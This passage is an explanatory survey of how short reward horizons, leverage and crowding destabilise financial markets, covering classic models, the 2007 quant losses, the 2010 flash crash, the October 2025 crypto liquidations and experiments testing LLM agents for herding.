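Traders who manage other people's money may be unable to wait for prices to correct. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) studied this problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage*. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing, or something very similar, where it is expensive. In their example, a contract on German government bonds costs DM240,000 in London and an identical one costs DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt puts down deposits of DM6,500 and earns DM5,000 when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the trader must pay the exchange DM5,000. Anyone who entered the trade then would earn twice as much, but the original trader may have run out of money.

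Clients often can't judge a complicated strategy, so they look at its returns. After a loss, they can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so it can be rational to withdraw their money. Shleifer and Vishny model how this affects prices. Suppose an asset is worth $100 million, and pessimistic noise traders would push its price down to $70 million today and $60 million tomorrow. Arbitrage funds have $20 million to invest. For every dollar they lose, their clients withdraw another dollar.

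| What the funds do | Price today | Price tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Invest nothing | $70m | $60m |
| Invest $10m today and the rest tomorrow | $80m | $80m |
| Invest $20m today; clients leave their money in | $90m | $77m |
| Invest $20m today; clients withdraw after losses | $90m | $72m |

In the last row, the funds lose $4 million and their clients withdraw another $4 million, so the funds have to sell a quarter of their holding. They sell just as the gain from waiting for the price to recover has risen from 11% to 39%. Funds that foresee this may hold money back, which leaves the price further from fundamental value now but protects it later.

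### Studying what everyone else studies

Traders with short horizons may also choose to learn the wrong things. In *Herd on the Street* (1990; final version 1992), Froot, Scharfstein and Stein pointed out that private information is useless to someone who sells before the price reflects it.

Suppose a share is worth $100 plus two unknown amounts, a and b, each equally likely to be +$4 or −$4. Each trader has time to study only one of them. The traders place their orders at the same time, but the market fills a random half early and the rest late. Everyone sells soon afterwards. Now suppose everyone studies a and finds that it is +$4. The early orders push the price to $102, and the late ones push it to $103. Traders whose orders fill early make $1 a share by selling at $103, and the others make nothing, so the average profit is 50 cents a share.

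Suppose one trader studies b instead and finds it is also +$4. Nobody else is trading on b, so the price won't reflect it by the time this trader sells, and the expected profit is zero. The trader does better only if the share's true value becomes public before the sale.

| Expected profit per share | Value still hidden at the sale | Value public before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Studying a with everyone else | $0.50 | $1.50 |
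| Studying b alone | $0 | $4.00 |

If q is the chance that the value becomes public in time, studying a earns 0.50 + q dollars on average and studying b earns 4q dollars. Studying b is more profitable only if q is more than one in six. A trader who can always wait for the value to become public has a q of 1 and earns far more by studying what others have ignored. Long-horizon traders therefore spread out across different kinds of information, while short-horizon traders may all study the same kind.

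Froot and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved their full model numerically for 20 traders. When the value had a 25% chance of becoming public in time, half the traders studied each signal, which made prices as informative as possible. When the chance was only 5%, they concentrated on one signal.

Under unusual conditions, the traders could even concentrate on a signal unrelated to the share's value, such as a meaningless pattern in a price chart. Some traders must still know the true value, because otherwise market makers would learn nothing from the orders and not change their prices. In the 20-trader example, most traders could study the meaningless signal when q was 0.5%, but none would when q was 1.5%. Concentration on a useful signal is therefore a much more plausible danger than concentration on noise.

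The result also depends on who buys the shares at the end. If a new group of informed traders is certain to arrive and hold the shares until they pay out, the price will reflect both a and b, and the first group has no reason to concentrate on one. The authors suggest that traders could again concentrate on one if each generation is unsure what the next will study, but they only sketch that version of the model.

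This kind of error would be hard to detect from prices alone. In the model, the price is always the market makers' best estimate given the orders they see, so past prices do not predict future ones. But the price leaves out any information that nobody studied. If a is a company's current earnings, b is the value of its research, and traders study only a, then managers who are paid according to the share price have a reason to neglect research.

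### Guessing what other traders will guess

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and whoever comes closest to the average choice wins. Each contestant therefore tries to predict what the others will pick instead of choosing their own favourites, knowing that the others are doing the same.

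*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows how this can give public news too much influence over prices. Suppose a public report values a share at $100. Each trader also has a private estimate that is as reliable as the report, and these estimates average $108, the true value. Each trader takes the midpoint between the report's value and their own estimate, so the average opinion is $104.

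A trader who will sell tomorrow needs to predict tomorrow's average opinion. Someone with a private estimate of $108 believes the share is worth $104, so they expect other people's private estimates to average $104 too. Since the others will also take the public report into account, the trader expects their opinions to average $102. With one more round of trading before the share pays out, the same reasoning gives $101. The price would therefore rise from $101 to $102 to $104 over three rounds, even if nobody learned anything new. In general, if w is the weight traders give their private estimate and k is the number of rounds left, the price is 100 + 8 × wᵏ dollars.

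This example leaves out that traders can learn from earlier prices. When Allen and colleagues include this, the price gets closer to the true value, but in every round except the last it is still further from that value, on average, than the traders' average opinion is. The effect fades as traders become more willing to take risks, because they then trade more heavily on what they know and prices reveal it. Allen and colleagues' model leaves the practical size of the effect uncertain, and they cite simulations by Philippe Bacchetta and Eric van Wincoop in which replacing short-lived traders with long-lived ones made little difference.

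### Buying early to draw in trend followers

Informed traders can also deliberately make a price less accurate. De Long and his co-authors showed how in another 1990 paper, *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*. The positive-feedback traders in the paper buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The AI agents that followed recent price moves on Barton and colleagues' futures platform fit this description.

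Suppose a share costs $100 today, and a few speculators learn that news tomorrow will raise its fundamental value to $110. For every dollar the price rises today, trend followers will buy enough tomorrow to push the price 50 cents above fundamental value. If the speculators did nothing, the price would stay at $100 today and rise to $110 tomorrow, which is correct. But they will buy today as long as the price is below what they expect tomorrow. Competition between them therefore makes today's price, P, equal to tomorrow's:

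P = 110 + 0.5 × (P − 100)

This gives a price of $120. The speculators know the share is worth only $110, but they can sell it to trend followers for $120. If the trend followers' response were 80 cents per dollar instead of 50, the price would reach $150. The speculators' early purchases create the rise that attracts the trend followers, so better-informed traders make the price less accurate.

Short reward horizons make buying an overpriced share more attractive, because a trader who can't wait for the price to fall may prefer to profit while it rises. An agent that plans many steps ahead could also use this strategy.

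Hong and Stein's *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets* models a market in which news spreads gradually, so prices initially move too little and traders can profit by following the trend. But if those traders use only simple rules, their buying eventually pushes prices too far. An agent tested over a short period might therefore look successful while contributing to a later fall in prices.

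### How short-term trading can help

Markets also need traders who hold positions briefly. A market maker that buys from one investor at 10:00 and sells to another at 10:05 means neither has to wait for the other. Forcing every trader to hold for months would remove this service. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, notes that algorithmic market makers already supply most of the liquidity in markets where algorithms trade, and that human traders could not replace them if someone switched them off.

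Short-term trading can also make prices more accurate. Cespa and Vives (2015), in *The Beauty Contest and Short-Term Trading*, studied a market much like the one in Allen and colleagues' model, but changed an assumption about liquidity traders, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to what an asset is worth, such as a fund that has to return money to its clients. Allen and colleagues assumed that these traders' orders in one period are unrelated to their orders in the next. Cespa and Vives let the orders persist, so a fund selling this month will probably still be selling next month.

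Short-horizon trading can produce two very different outcomes. If informed traders trade heavily on what they know in the first period, the first price already contains most of their information. Other traders can then infer that a large order in the second period probably comes from a liquidity trader, so they accept it without changing the price much. This makes the second price more predictable, which makes it safer for informed traders to trade heavily in the first period. But if they trade cautiously, the first price contains little information and later orders move the price more, so heavy trading is riskier and they have reason to stay cautious.

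In the good outcome, the price is closer to fundamental value than the traders' average opinion is, volatility is low and liquidity is high. The bad outcome is the reverse on all three counts. The good outcome can occur only when public information is neither too poor nor too precise. When both outcomes are possible, the model does not determine which one a market will reach.

The assumption that liquidity trading persists is realistic. Cespa and Vives cite an estimate from US data that 95–97% of liquidity traders' positions remain after a year. Their result means that regulators cannot conclude from short horizons alone that prices will be wrong. They would also need to know how heavily informed traders are trading and where the other orders come from.

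AI could push a market towards the bad outcome if people stop understanding why prices move. Brunnermeier argues that AI agents' trades could then act like noise-trader risk for humans with short horizons, who would become less willing to buy when prices fall. He presents this as a scenario to prepare for and does not measure how often it happens.

### Which assumptions fit an AI trading agent?

Economists often explain short horizons by people's careers, since pension funds, for example, may review their managers every three years. An AI agent has no career, but its reward can have a similar effect. If the reward is the change in the account's value after each step, a fall in price counts as a loss even when the agent keeps its position. Suppose an agent trades once a day and expects to profit when a mispricing ends in 200 trading days. With a discount factor of 0.99, it gives that profit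 13% of the weight of the same profit today, and with a factor of 0.9, practically none.

The assumption that traders dislike risk may not apply to AI agents. An agent rewarded for dollar profit alone is indifferent to risk, so noise-trader risk would not deter it from betting against a mispricing that it expects to shrink by the next step. The public-news effect would also fade. Rewarding dollar profit alone can ruin an agent's owner, but it could make prices more accurate in these two models, as long as the agent's estimates are right and it can still borrow. It would not solve the problems in Froot and colleagues' model or Shleifer and Vishny's, because the traders in the first and the fund managers in the second are already indifferent to risk.

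An agent can also end up copying other traders without considering what they believe. Suppose its developers train it to predict prices ten minutes ahead. Training will favour whatever has moved prices within ten minutes in the past, including news that mattered only because other traders reacted to it. Information that takes a year to affect the price will look useless. The traders in Froot and colleagues' model choose for themselves what to study, whereas what the agent studies is determined by its training or by the data its developer selects.

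An agent with a long reward horizon can still face the pressures of a human career if its owner evaluates it over short periods. An owner who withdraws money after a bad month has the same effect on prices as the clients in Shleifer and Vishny's model. The agent may handle this worse than a human fund manager would, because unless its training included withdrawals, it has no reason to keep money in reserve in case the mispricing gets worse. Jann (2015) finds that short evaluation periods can also keep informed traders out of the market, because they trade only if they expect the price to adjust soon.

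Evaluation also affects which strategies survive. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that traders who push prices away from fundamental value must buy high and sell low, and so will lose their money and disappear. De Long and colleagues found that noise traders who are moderately too optimistic can instead earn higher average returns than informed traders, because they hold more of the asset that their own trading has made riskier and cheaper. If new investors copy whichever strategy recently earned more, and the asset's income is uncertain, noise traders never die out and may take over most of the market. If new investors also consider the risk behind those returns, noise traders dwindle to almost nothing. An owner who picks the agent with last month's highest profit is ignoring that risk and using the selection rule that lets noise traders survive.

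## How do one trader's losses spread to the others?

When a margin call or a fund's own risk limit forces a sale, the sale can lower prices and push other indebted investors past their limits, forcing them to sell too. This selling of assets to repay debt, called deleveraging, can spread through a market even if nobody panics or copies anyone else.

### Forced sales with one, two and three funds

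Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of debt. Its leverage is ten, and its risk rule is to keep it there. If the shares fall by 1%, they are worth $99 million. The debt is still $90 million, so the fund's own money has dropped to $9 million and its leverage has risen to 11. To return to ten, the fund must sell $9 million of shares and repay debt with the proceeds.

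If each $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.05%, the fund's sale lowers it by another 0.45%. This new loss requires the fund to sell about $4 million more, which lowers the price by about another 0.2%, and so on. If we ignore that the fund's holding shrinks as it sells, each fall is 0.45 times as large as the one before. Together, the falls are 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, times as large as the first, so a 1% fall becomes a fall of about 1.8%.

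If two identical funds own the shares, each sells $9 million after the first fall, and the price drops by another 0.9%. Repeated rounds of sales bring the total fall to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the original. With three funds, the first round of sales pushes the price down by 1.35%, which is more than the fall that started it. Each round is larger than the last, and the sum has no limit.

In reality the selling must stop, because the funds have fewer shares to sell after each round. The last column of the table includes this effect.

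| Number of funds | Further fall after the first round of sales | Total fall if holdings stay fixed | Total fall if holdings shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.90% | 10% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 1.35% | no limit | 9.4% |

By the time the three funds stop selling, each has sold about 60% of its shares and lost about two-thirds of its own money. Without forced sales, the same 1% fall would have cost each fund a tenth of its own money.

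Each fund's rule is prudent when considered alone. A fund that never reduced its debt would lose everything in a 10% fall. A risk manager who tested the rule on past prices would probably find that it limited losses, because the fund's own sales can't change those prices. Tests of AI trading agents on past data usually have the same flaw, and testing each agent separately would not reveal what several do together.

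The strength of the feedback depends on four quantities. If n funds each hold H million dollars of shares at leverage L, and each million dollars of sales lowers the price by a fraction i, then each fall causes a further fall that is f times as large:

f = n × H × (L − 1) × i

For one fund, f is 1 × 100 × 9 × 0.0005, or 0.45. If the three funds had the same holdings but kept their leverage at five, f would be 0.6 instead of 1.35, and a 1% price fall would grow to 2.5%, even with fixed holdings. Liquidity matters as much as the number of funds, because if each sale moved the price twice as far, one fund would do as much damage as two did before.

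The losses can also spread to unrelated assets. A fund that has lost money on mortgages can sell shares in a supermarket to repay its lenders. If the sale pushes down the share price, the supermarket's other shareholders lose money for reasons unrelated to its business.

### When lenders tighten their terms

In the example, each fund's leverage limit stays the same throughout the fall. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, studies what happens when lenders can change that limit. They do so through the margin, which is the smallest share of a holding that a fund must pay for with its own money. Raising the margin from 10% to 12.5% lowers the maximum leverage from ten to eight.

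After the 1% fall, the fund in the example has $9 million of its own money, which supports a holding of $90 million at a 10% margin. If the lender responds to the fall by raising the margin to 12.5%, the same money supports only $72 million. The fund must then sell $27 million of shares instead of $9 million, and the price falls by 1.35% instead of 0.45%. This equals the first-round fall caused by three funds at the 10% margin.

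Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe two feedback loops. In a loss spiral, falling prices force traders to sell, which pushes prices down further. In a margin spiral, illiquid markets lead to higher margins, which make markets even less liquid. Each spiral worsens the other, so together they do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Lenders have reason to raise margins at the worst time because they often can't tell whether a price fell because of bad news or because someone had to sell. Large price moves tend to follow other large ones, so a forced sale can look like the start of a dangerous period. If lenders knew the fall was temporary, they could safely lower margins instead, because a price below fundamental value has room to recover.

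Margins on S&P 500 futures, contracts that let traders bet on or insure against moves in the index, rose during the market crises of 1987, 1990, 1998 and 2007. In October 1987, the margin rose from $5,000 to $15,000 per contract. This fits the theory but does not show how much of each fall the higher margins caused, since exchanges would raise margins after a big fall whatever caused it.

In the model, liquidity can also seem plentiful and then vanish. A small loss hardly affects how much traders are willing to buy while they have much more capital than they need, but the same loss can make them pull back sharply once they are close to their limits. In between, the market can settle into either of two self-sustaining states, one with easy trading and low margins and the other with difficult trading and high margins. Measurements from calm days may therefore be a poor guide to how the market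 will cope with a large sale.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen point to the financial crisis that began in 2007. Losses on risky US mortgages came to several hundred billion dollars, or about 5% of the stock market's value, but by late 2008 the stock market had lost more than $8 trillion. Forced selling caused only part of the difference, because the economic outlook had also worsened. But many of the mortgages were held by banks and funds with a lot of short-term debt, the investors most likely to have to sell.

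### Why AI could make a run faster

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI makes this kind of crisis more likely, more complete and faster. In their model, each trader chooses either to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. The financial system's resilience, θ, is the share of traders it can lose without a crisis. A trader who stays pays a cost c and receives b if there is no crisis. A trader who runs neither gains nor loses anything.

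Traders have only an imprecise estimate of the system's resilience, θ, which is the share of traders it can lose and still survive. Staying costs c and earns b if the system survives. A trader who is undecided between staying and running treats every share of others running, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, so staying is worth bθ − c on average. This is zero when θ equals c/b, so traders run if they think resilience is below that level. If b is 2 and c is 1, the threshold is 50%. A system that could survive the loss of 40% of its traders would still collapse, because nearly everyone would leave, expecting others to do the same.

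More accurate information makes traders act more alike, but it does not change this threshold. When estimates of resilience are poor, some people run from a sound system and others stay in a doomed one, so the change from calm to crisis is more gradual. If AI gives everyone a precise estimate, almost nobody runs until resilience falls just below the threshold, and then almost everybody does.

Speed does raise the threshold. Suppose that human traders who try to get out succeed with probability p, while AI traders always succeed, and that AI traders make up a share μ of the market. The threshold becomes:

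θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

If c/b is 50% and humans who try to leave succeed 60% of the time, the threshold is 30% in a market of humans, 40% when half the traders are AI and 50% when all are. A system that could survive losing 35% of its traders would be safe in the human market but would collapse in the mixed one. People who are too slow to leave do not drain the system, so replacing them with faster traders removes some of its protection.

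The equation represents AI only as the ability to get out reliably, so a fast program with fixed rules would have the same effect, but a slow LLM agent that waits for its owner's approval would not. The model also leaves out time, so it implies that crises will happen in more situations, but not that they will take minutes instead of days. Danielsson and Uthemann base their argument for faster crises on how quickly AI can analyse data and trade, and on research into past automated-trading crashes.

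They also expect AI to absorb small shocks, so everyday volatility may fall while rare crashes get worse. If they are right, several calm years with many AI traders would be poor evidence that the market had become safer.

### August 2007: funds with similar portfolios

In the second week of August 2007, some of the world's most successful hedge funds suddenly lost large amounts of money. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, mostly for institutions and wealthy people. These funds used computer models to pick shares and were supposed to make money whether the market rose or fell. For every dollar of shares they bought, they borrowed and sold about a dollar of other shares, which they hoped to buy back later at a lower price.

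*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects reports of quantitative funds losing between 5% and 30% for the month to date. The funds lost heavily on Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, even though the S&P 500 rose on both days. They kept losing on Thursday, when the index fell by almost 3%, and then recovered much of the loss on Friday. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a bell curve, not even one such move would be expected in the history of the universe. The risk models misrepresented how these shares could move together.

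Hedge funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Every day, it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. They ran it on more than 3,700 US stocks, first with $1 of purchases and $1 of bets against shares for every dollar of the fund's own money, and then with $4 of each, which they considered realistic for the time.

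| | Tuesday 7 August | Wednesday 8 August | Thursday 9 August | Friday 10 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 on each side | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| $4 on each side | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

With the higher leverage, a fund would have lost a quarter of its money by Thursday evening. Friday's rebound would have reduced its four-day loss to about 7% if it had kept all its positions, but only to about 16% if it had halved them on Thursday evening to reduce its risk. Many real funds cut their positions during the week, which added to the selling and made them miss part of the recovery.

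Khandani and Lo think one large fund or bank trading desk started the fall by quickly selling a portfolio of this type, perhaps to meet margin calls on its losses in the mortgage market. The seller is unlikely to have been an ordinary fund that only owned shares, because the overall market rose on the first two days. Friday's recovery suggests that forced trades had moved prices earlier in the week, because bad news about hundreds of companies would not usually reverse in a day. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns of a similar strategy that August with the path a model predicts when many traders sell the same positions at once. The comparison illustrates the theory but doesn't show who sold.

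The damage spread so far because of crowding. Many traders held similar positions, so sales by some hurt all the others. The funds had studied the same historical data, found the same patterns and often used the same commercial software to control their risks. Competition among them had also made the strategy less profitable. The simulated version earned an average of 1.38% a day before costs in 1995 but only 0.15% in 2006. By 2006, a fund would have needed almost four times as much leverage to earn as much as it had in 1998. The funds had become both more alike and more indebted, which raises n and L in the feedback formula.

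A second paper with the same main title, by Khandani and Lo (2008), used records of individual trades to date the selling more precisely. Portfolios built on well-known measures, such as a company's accounting value compared with its share price, had been losing money since July. The paper's simulations point to a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 am, and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until 1:00 pm. From 8 August, firms that normally buy what others are rushing to sell appear to have reduced their trading, so the funds' losses came partly from a shortage of buyers as well as from the heavy selling.

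Khandani and Lo stress that this evidence is still indirect. In 2007, they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even the traders involved had understood the event as a whole. A fund could see its own losses and sales, but not how many others held the same shares.

### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices followed by a rapid recovery. The best-known one happened in the US on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the US futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

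According to the official account quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, and the company wanted to protect the shares it owned against further falls. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly that meant selling.

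Fast trading firms and other buyers bought the first contracts. Some of them sold shares or index funds at the same time to balance their purchases, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:45 pm, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's safety system then stopped trading for five seconds, and the E-mini began to recover.

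Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Some private investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level, and these were triggered when there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 pm, most prices were back to normal.

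High-frequency traders, firms whose computers can trade many times a second, received much of the blame for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined their trades using records that identified every account in the E-mini market, and found that the firms traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the mutual fund company wanted to sell. The two groups could not have absorbed the sale without taking much larger risks than usual.

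Fast traders may have made the Flash Crash worse. Kyle's slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, describe a "hot potato" effect, in which these traders passed contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, which determined how much a mutual fund company's program tried to sell. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders doubled the volume by trading with each other, it would try to sell 9,000, even though no new investors had arrived to buy them. The fast traders' programs and the selling program affected each other's trading, though none was designed to cause a crash.

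The exchange that runs the E-mini market disputed that the large sale was the main cause, because the seller accounted for only 1.3% of the day's trading and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes. The official figures also imply that the seller made more than half of its sales after prices had started to recover. These objections are reasonable, though the exchange had an interest in defending its market.

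The sale's share of trading volume can understate its importance, because much of that volume came from firms that bought and sold again within seconds and so did not take on the risk for long. The 35,000 contracts sold in 13 minutes were nearly six times the 6,000 that those firms were willing to hold. The sale plausibly triggered the crash, but the depth of the fall also depended on how few buyers remained.

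Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners at the time, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, which helps explain why sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the large sale began.

Links between markets also broke down. Usually, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it follows, arbitrage traders buy it and sell the shares, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in another. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* presents evidence that this arbitrage stopped working, leaving a large seller to rely on the buyers in a single market. Researchers writing for INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, found a similar pattern in individual shares. Just before the crash, the same share had different prices on different exchanges, and the shares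 whose prices diverged first also crashed first. The breakdown may have caused the fall, but nervous traders could also have caused both.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating E-mini prices, including on the day of the 2010 flash crash, by placing large orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

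### October 2025: forced sales in crypto markets

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000 that day, and many smaller cryptocurrencies fell much further. CoinGlass, a company that collects data from crypto exchanges, counted more than $19 billion of leveraged positions that exchanges forcibly closed within 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded. About 1.6 million traders had positions closed. Their own losses were much smaller than $19 billion, because that figure measures the full size of the positions.

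A crypto exchange's software closes a losing position automatically as soon as the money behind it has nearly run out, whereas a stockbroker may give a customer some time to add money after a margin call. A 5% fall wipes out a trader with leverage of 20, a 10% fall wipes out one with leverage of 10, and a 20% fall wipes out one with leverage of 5. When the exchange sells the positions of the most indebted traders, it can push the price down to the level that wipes out the next group. Bitcoin fell far enough that day to wipe out anyone who had bought at the top with leverage above about 7 and had not added money.

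Some exchanges also passed losses on to traders who had made the right bet. If an exchange can't close a losing position at a price that covers the debt, it first uses an insurance fund. If that is not enough, it can close profitable positions on the other side, a process called auto-deleveraging. This can badly hurt a trader who owns one cryptocurrency and has bet against another to reduce their risk, because the exchange may close the profitable bet during the crash and leave them with only the currency that is falling.

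Some traders blamed Binance, the largest exchange, for making the crash worse. Many of its customers had used USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, as security for their loans. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while it stayed close to $1 elsewhere, so the exchange's software greatly undervalued those customers' security. Binance paid about $283 million in compensation, but said that the wider market had reached its lowest point before the token's price collapsed. If that is correct, the fall in USDe added to some customers' losses but did not start the crash.

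### How much did short horizons matter?

An agent's reward horizon doesn't affect how much it is forced to sell. If two funds have the same holdings, leverage and limit, both must sell the same $9 million, even if one plans for the next 30 years and the other for the next hour. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that financial institutions seek profit in normal times but run when they fear for their survival. A trader who cares about the distant future has a particularly strong reason to survive.

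A short horizon can still make a crash more likely by affecting the choices an agent makes beforehand. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that traders who might reach their borrowing limit should keep some capacity in reserve. Suppose the fund with $10 million of its own money held only $80 million of shares, although its limit would allow $100 million. The shares could then fall by about 2.8% before it had to sell any, but the fund would give up about a fifth of its usual trading profit. An agent with a short reward horizon has more reason to borrow up to the limit, because the extra profit comes now and the crash may be years away.

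Short holding periods can also leave a market without buyers. On 6 May 2010, most prices recovered within about 20 minutes of the bottom, but fast traders were unwilling to hold large positions even for that long. In August 2007, Khandani and Lo's simulated market-making strategy earned more the longer it held its positions. A trader needed secure funding to benefit from waiting, because a lender could force a sale before prices recovered.

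The history of the simulated hedge fund strategy suggests that crowding and leverage mattered at least as much as the holding period. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt, and Long-Term Capital Management, a very large and highly indebted hedge fund, came close to collapse. Khandani and Lo found no clear effect on the simulated strategy, even though many other investments lost heavily. Nine years later, the strategy suffered a severe loss after trouble in another part of the financial system. It changed its positions every day in both years, so a shorter holding period cannot explain the difference. But by 2007, more money was invested in similar strategies, and the funds were probably using much more leverage.

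These episodes also provide little direct evidence about AI trading agents. The mutual fund company's selling program in 2010 followed a rule about volume, and crypto exchanges closed positions according to rules about money. The mutual fund company was also selling to insure shares it already owned, not to make a quick profit. Brunnermeier warned in August 2026 that AI traders could make markets more erratic, but he links both of his examples, the flash crash of 2010 and a sudden jump in US government bond prices in 2014, to algorithmic and high-frequency trading.

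Learning agents could behave better or worse than those programs. An agent that had learned from many crashes might recognise a forced sale and buy, as the most successful traders did in August 2007. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that it could instead learn to exploit other algorithms in trouble, for example by selling ahead of a fund that is about to reach its limit. Most high-frequency programs trade one asset or a few closely related ones, but a learning agent could do this across many markets at once.

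The LLM agents on Barton and colleagues' futures platform traded with practice money, so forcibly closing their accounts did not move real prices. We therefore can't tell from these closures whether one agent's forced sale would cause the next.

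## Do AI agents follow the crowd or run for the exit?

A margin call forces an agent to sell, but in many market falls, traders who could wait sell because they expect others to sell first. Researchers have begun to test how AI agents make this choice, using games that economists designed for people. Herding strictly means setting aside your own information to follow others, but people also use the word for selling before everyone else does and for buying because prices have been rising. An agent can resist one of these behaviours and still be prone to another.

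### Copying other traders

Suppose a share costs 50 and is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Traders decide in turn. Each sees what earlier traders did and has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. If the first two traders buy, they probably both had good signals. Two good signals outweigh one bad one, so even if the third trader has a bad signal, there is still a 70% chance that the share is worth 100. The third trader should therefore buy whatever their signal is. The fourth trader learns nothing from that purchase and faces the same choice, so everyone buys from then on. Economists call this an information cascade. If the share is worthless, there is a 9% chance that the first two signals are both wrong and start a cascade of buying.

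A price that responds to trades can prevent this. After two purchases, a market maker who knows that both buyers had signals raises the price to about 84. A third trader with a bad signal still values the share at 70 and should therefore sell. But if the market maker thinks most orders come from traders without signals, two purchases raise the price only to about 58. A third trader who knows that most of the buyers had signals values the share at about 69 even with a bad signal, so following the crowd is profitable again.

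In a study published in 2009, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tested both kinds of price on 32 finance professionals in London. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve repeated the experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. In each round, eight copies of a model stated what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, and a computer picked one copy to trade.

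| | Professionals, price adjusts fully | LLM agents, price adjusts fully | Professionals, price adjusts slowly | LLM agents, price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Don't trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
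| Do the opposite of the signal | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents' explanations suggest that they relied on their own signals mainly because they ignored other traders' decisions. In about 63% of the explanations, the agent valued the share at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one, regardless of earlier trades. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the share at 30. The low price reflected other traders' sales, and the correct estimate was about 7.

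This habit also explains the 9% of cases in which agents made the same trade whatever their signal, always against the crowd. When the price adjusted slowly, following the crowd was the most profitable choice in 37% of decisions, but the agents never did it. The experiment is good evidence that these models did not copy others by default, but weaker evidence that they understood the market.

### Telling an agent to make money

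Hansen and Lee also tried giving the models a profit motive, telling some that they were professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits and others that they were robo-advisers programmed to maximise their payoff. Neither description changed the trades much. Making the experiment's currency, the lira, worthless or worth £1 million a unit also had little effect.

The agents did begin to herd when the researchers told them in the prompt which trade was best each time, including when it was "optimal to follow the herd". With this advice and a slowly adjusting price, they herded in 47% of decisions, although herding was the best choice in 82%. Their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 lire per decision. The paper's summary describes these agents as guided to maximise profit, but the researchers also told them which trades would do so.

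Adding "maximise profit" to an agent's prompt may therefore change its behaviour little. Training on profit could have a much larger effect, because it would reward the agent each time it followed the crowd and earned more. The resulting agent could herd even if the original model did not, and other traders would then learn nothing about its own signal from its trades. Hansen and Lee did not train any models, so this remains a prediction.

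The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter, such as the colours of the signals. The original signals were white for good and blue for bad. When the researchers changed them to red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, and Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd without being advised to. The newer Claude 3.7 behaved much as before.

### Leaving a fund before the others

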